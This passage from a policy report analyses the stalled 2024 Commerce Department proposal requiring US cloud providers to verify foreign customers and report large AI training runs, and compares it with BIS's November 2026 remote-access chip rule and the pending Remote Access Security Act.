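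The objection is therefore only partly right. Providers can identify the few customers worth asking, but they depend on those customers for most of what the report requires. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's own certification. That would be fair to providers, but a customer could lie. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that developers might also split a training run among several providers. In the example, three providers would each rent out about 23 million chip-hours, and all three would rule the customer out.

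### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection was that the AI training report would make providers break a federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant. Infrastructure-as-a-service providers offer both, and the report would require them to give Commerce customer records without any such process. BSA, SIIA, Voci, CDT and the Global Network Initiative all raised this objection.

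Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, explained why the emergency powers statute probably would not settle the matter in Commerce's favor. Salgado had run law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence. A regulation or executive order cannot override a statute. Where two statutes conflict, courts generally prefer the later and more specific one, which here is the privacy law. Congress included an exception in that law for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but not for emergencies that a president declares under the emergency powers statute.

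Salgado and Litt acknowledged that Commerce might have an answer, but they found none in the proposal. One possible answer is customer consent, since the law permits disclosure with it, and a provider could perhaps ask for it in its contracts. But CDT thought the consent exception did not apply, and the proposed rule did not require providers to obtain consent.

To avoid the conflict, BSA proposed that foreign customers notify the government themselves and that providers only check that they had done so. CDT preferred to drop the reporting requirement or limit it to companies the Act didn't cover. Neither approach would have stopped the identity checks. CDT accepted that the Act allowed providers to keep the records, which investigators could then obtain with a subpoena or court order.

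### The trigger for a report

Commenters also objected that the rule did not make clear which models it covered. The definition included models with capabilities that "could be used" in a cyberattack. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought this would cover most recent language models, because they can write computer code. CDT thought it covered almost any system that generates text or images, because the list of capabilities included disinformation. The rule also covered any transaction that "could result" in training such a model. SIIA argued that this described almost any purchase of computing power.

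The technical conditions that BIS planned to publish later could narrow the definition considerably. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that these conditions would create new legal duties, and that Commerce therefore could not issue them as interpretations without another round of public comment.

BSA's threshold of 10^26 FLOP came from Biden's AI order. A number would be much easier to apply than a judgment about what a model might do. BSA admitted that the threshold would cover some customers who were not training models and miss powerful smaller models. It still thought know-your-customer (KYC) requirements could be useful for AI if they focused on the most capable models. Feldgoise and Dohmen also considered a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best option, and wanted BIS to revise it as the technology changed.

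Voci proposed requiring a report only if the customer used chips subject to certain export controls and passed the threshold within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit would protect customers who reached 10^26 FLOP over several years of other work. But in the example, the company with 40,000 chips would trigger a report and the one with 10,000 would not, although both would use the same amount of computing to train their models. Anyone using fewer than about 32,000 of these chips could avoid reporting by training more slowly.

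Even with a better threshold, training might be the wrong thing to monitor. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that criminals had already used Llama 2, a model anyone could download, for malicious cyber activity. Criminals who use a downloaded model don't need to train a large one. Feldgoise and Dohmen asked BIS to explain why it wanted to monitor training rather than use, and to identify any other risks it had in mind. Allison and Triolo suggested that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in the cloud that export controls stopped them from buying, and the reports would show the US government which companies were doing so. That is a stronger reason to monitor training, but BIS had justified the reports by citing the danger of cyberattacks.

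### Whether to wait for allies

Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS to go ahead with identity checks but delay the AI training report until allies agreed to adopt matching systems. The identity records would stay with the provider, whereas the AI report would send details of a foreign company's model to the US government. Allies might object on behalf of their own developers, who could avoid the requirement by using a non-US cloud provider.

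The drawback is that agreement might take years. Allison and Triolo wrote that the United States had struggled to get Japan and the Netherlands to match its controls on chipmaking equipment. They also thought officials could defend the American rule as narrow, because only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models. They wrote that most of the important AI companies in Europe and other democracies had already volunteered to share information about training.

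Allison and Triolo still preferred a multilateral system. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another, and cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had reported. BSA made a similar proposal. Such a system would ease the allies' concerns and the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but it would work less well for developers in countries outside the agreement. China would be the most important of those countries unless it joined, and Allison and Triolo expected that getting it to join would be difficult.

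## What became of the rule

BIS has apparently neither finalized the 2024 proposal nor withdrawn it. After comments closed, the law firm Akin, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, predicted a final rule with new duties for cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The Biden administration left office almost nine months later without issuing one. It was still interested in regulating AI, since in its last week BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the cloud rule as proposed when AGORA's editors collected a copy in March 2025.

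A proposed rule does not expire if the agency takes no action on it. The agency can withdraw it, schedule a final version, or leave it pending. The usual place to check a rule's status is the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in preparation. It groups rules by stage, including long-term actions that an agency does not expect to take within a year.

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the trade rules in two recent editions of Commerce's regulatory agenda. Its summary of the spring 2025 edition, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention the customer identification rule. It mentions a planned rule on cloud computing, but that rule concerned products from companies under a foreign adversary's control, not the foreign customers of American providers. Commerce published the next edition, the *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*,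 on August 14, 2026. The firm's summary of Commerce's 2026 plans, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the customer identification rule as upcoming, long-term, completed or withdrawn.

These summaries are selective, so the official agenda could contain an entry that the firm left out. But the firm included several rules on the technology supply chain, which belong to the same part of Commerce's regulations as the 2024 proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists only three BIS rules, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud rule's absence from that list shows only that it was not a top priority.

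The proposal is therefore best described as dormant. It imposes no duties on cloud providers, and BIS could still return to it. After almost three years, BIS would probably have to ask for comments again first, especially since one of the two executive orders behind the proposal has been revoked.

### The loss of Biden's order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his AI policy. Neither step withdrew the Commerce proposal, but the revocation removed part of its legal basis. Commerce can use the emergency powers statute only if the president delegates his powers under it. Biden's order had delegated them for the AI training report and for the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Commerce now has no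 instruction to impose either requirement and no clear power to do so.

The rest of the proposal, including the identity check for a provider's own foreign customers, has a firmer legal basis because it comes from Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in 2021. He did not revoke that order in January 2025, and it appears to still be in force, although the evidence is the lack of any known revocation rather than a recent official statement. The order set no deadline for final regulations.

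If Commerce finished only the parts of the rule that rest on the 2021 order, an American provider would have to verify a reseller in Oslo, but the reseller would not have to verify Tarn Mapping, the invented Norwegian company that rents its servers. Commerce could argue that the 2021 order already lets it reach resellers' customers, but then Biden would have had little reason to add the reseller requirement.

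### Why the rule stalled

BIS is not known to have explained why it did not finish the rule. The reasons may include the industry's objections, the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, the change of president or the revocation of Biden's order. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive on export controls for most of the first year and a half of Trump's second term, a period of heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. That could explain the delay after January 2025, but not the delay before it.

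There is no evidence that Microsoft's letter influenced the outcome. The outcome also differed from Microsoft's request for a rule requiring less data collection, and there is no sign that BIS ever drafted such a rule.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the subject of foreign cloud customers in November 2026, this time through export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect when BIS issued it, on November 19, with public comment to follow. It has its own docket and rulemaking number, so it is not a final version of the 2024 proposal. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

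The rule responds to a gap in earlier American controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traced the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that view in 2014. The firm thought the new rule narrowed this position but did not entirely overturn it.

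BIS narrowed it by controlling the chips that a data center needs to offer the service. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products.

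A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it later starts supplying such companies. One that was supplying them before the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

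Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate this figure for a chip, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. The hypothetical chip in the earlier training example had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Assuming 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

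- 1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 16,000 units per chip;
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

That threshold is low compared with the one BSA, the software trade group, had proposed for AI training reports. At the useful speed in the earlier example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The earlier customer with 10,000 chips would have more than 13 times the new threshold from the first day.

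Morrison Foerster noted that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources over a network and work as a unit. So an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among connected buildings. A customer might still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States, such as Microsoft, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies still applies.

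### How it compares with the 2024 proposal

The two rules both make cloud companies find out who their customers are, but they do so for different customers and with different consequences.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency powers statute and two executive orders | Export control regulations |
| Companies bound | American cloud infrastructure providers, and foreign resellers through them | American and foreign companies that export or transfer the chips, including data center operators |
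| Customers covered | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another listed country |
| Trigger | A foreign account; for the AI training report, knowledge that a transaction could result in training a covered model | Knowledge that a data center will supply more than the threshold to covered companies |
| Duty to the government | Annual certification, and a report within 15 days of a covered training transaction | A license before the export or transfer |

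Suppose Tarn rents 1,000 of the hypothetical chips from a Norwegian company that has its own data center in Oslo. The 2024 proposal would not apply, because no American provider is involved. The November rule would apply to the chips, but the operator would not need a license to serve Tarn, because Tarn has its headquarters in Norway and no foreign parent. If a company in Shanghai then bought Tarn, the operator would need a license to keep supplying that much computing power, so it would have to track changes in Tarn's ownership.

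The November trigger is easier to apply because it depends on how many chips a provider rents out rather than on what a customer's model might be able to do. It covers running models as well as training them, which partly answers Feldgoise and Dohmen, the Georgetown analysts who had asked why BIS wanted to monitor only training. The exemption for recommender systems still requires an operator to know something about its customer's work.

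The new rule is also stricter where it applies, because BIS can keep a data center from getting the chips by refusing a license. But it does little about the problem behind Trump's 2021 order, because a hacker who rents one ordinary server to steal data is far below the threshold and may not need an advanced chip at all.

### Data centers inside the United States

The November rule almost certainly does not apply to an American data center that rents chips to a Chinese company over the internet. The text is a little confusing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "overseas data centers" in the summary but to data centers "wherever located" in the background section.

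The stronger evidence that the rule is about data centers abroad is that it requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under the export regulations, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. Delivering chips to a data center in Virginia is none of these. The press release describes the target as data centers in third countries, and Johnson (2026) also reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule was about data centers abroad. It is unclear how the threshold applies when a foreign data center is linked to an American one.

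If a company in Shanghai rented 10,000 chips in Virginia from an American provider, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check the company's identity and, if the planned model qualified, to report the AI training. The November rule's controls on data centers would not require an identity check, a report or a license.

### The bill in Congress

A bill called the Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, brought it to the House floor on January 12, 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it 369 to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licenses for it and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) described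 this as a power over remote access to controlled items in the United States.

BIS could issue the November rule without this new power because the rule's requirement applied to shipments and transfers of chips. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, so it could require a license even if the chips had never left Virginia. Providers would have no new duties until BIS wrote rules. Those rules might lead providers to check customers' identities and owners to learn which customers required a license.

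The House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but it died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it and its Senate companion in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), arguing that it would close a "dangerous loophole". No Senate vote is known to have followed. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

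### Microsoft's position since 2025

No primary source has turned up for Microsoft's statements since 2025 on customer checks or remote access. The November rule gives it a new reason to take a public position. Microsoft would need to know which large customers of its overseas data centers have Chinese owners, but it would not have to verify every foreign customer with a website. That is closer to the targeted checks it asked for in 2024, although its 2023 plan did not distinguish customers by nationality. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.
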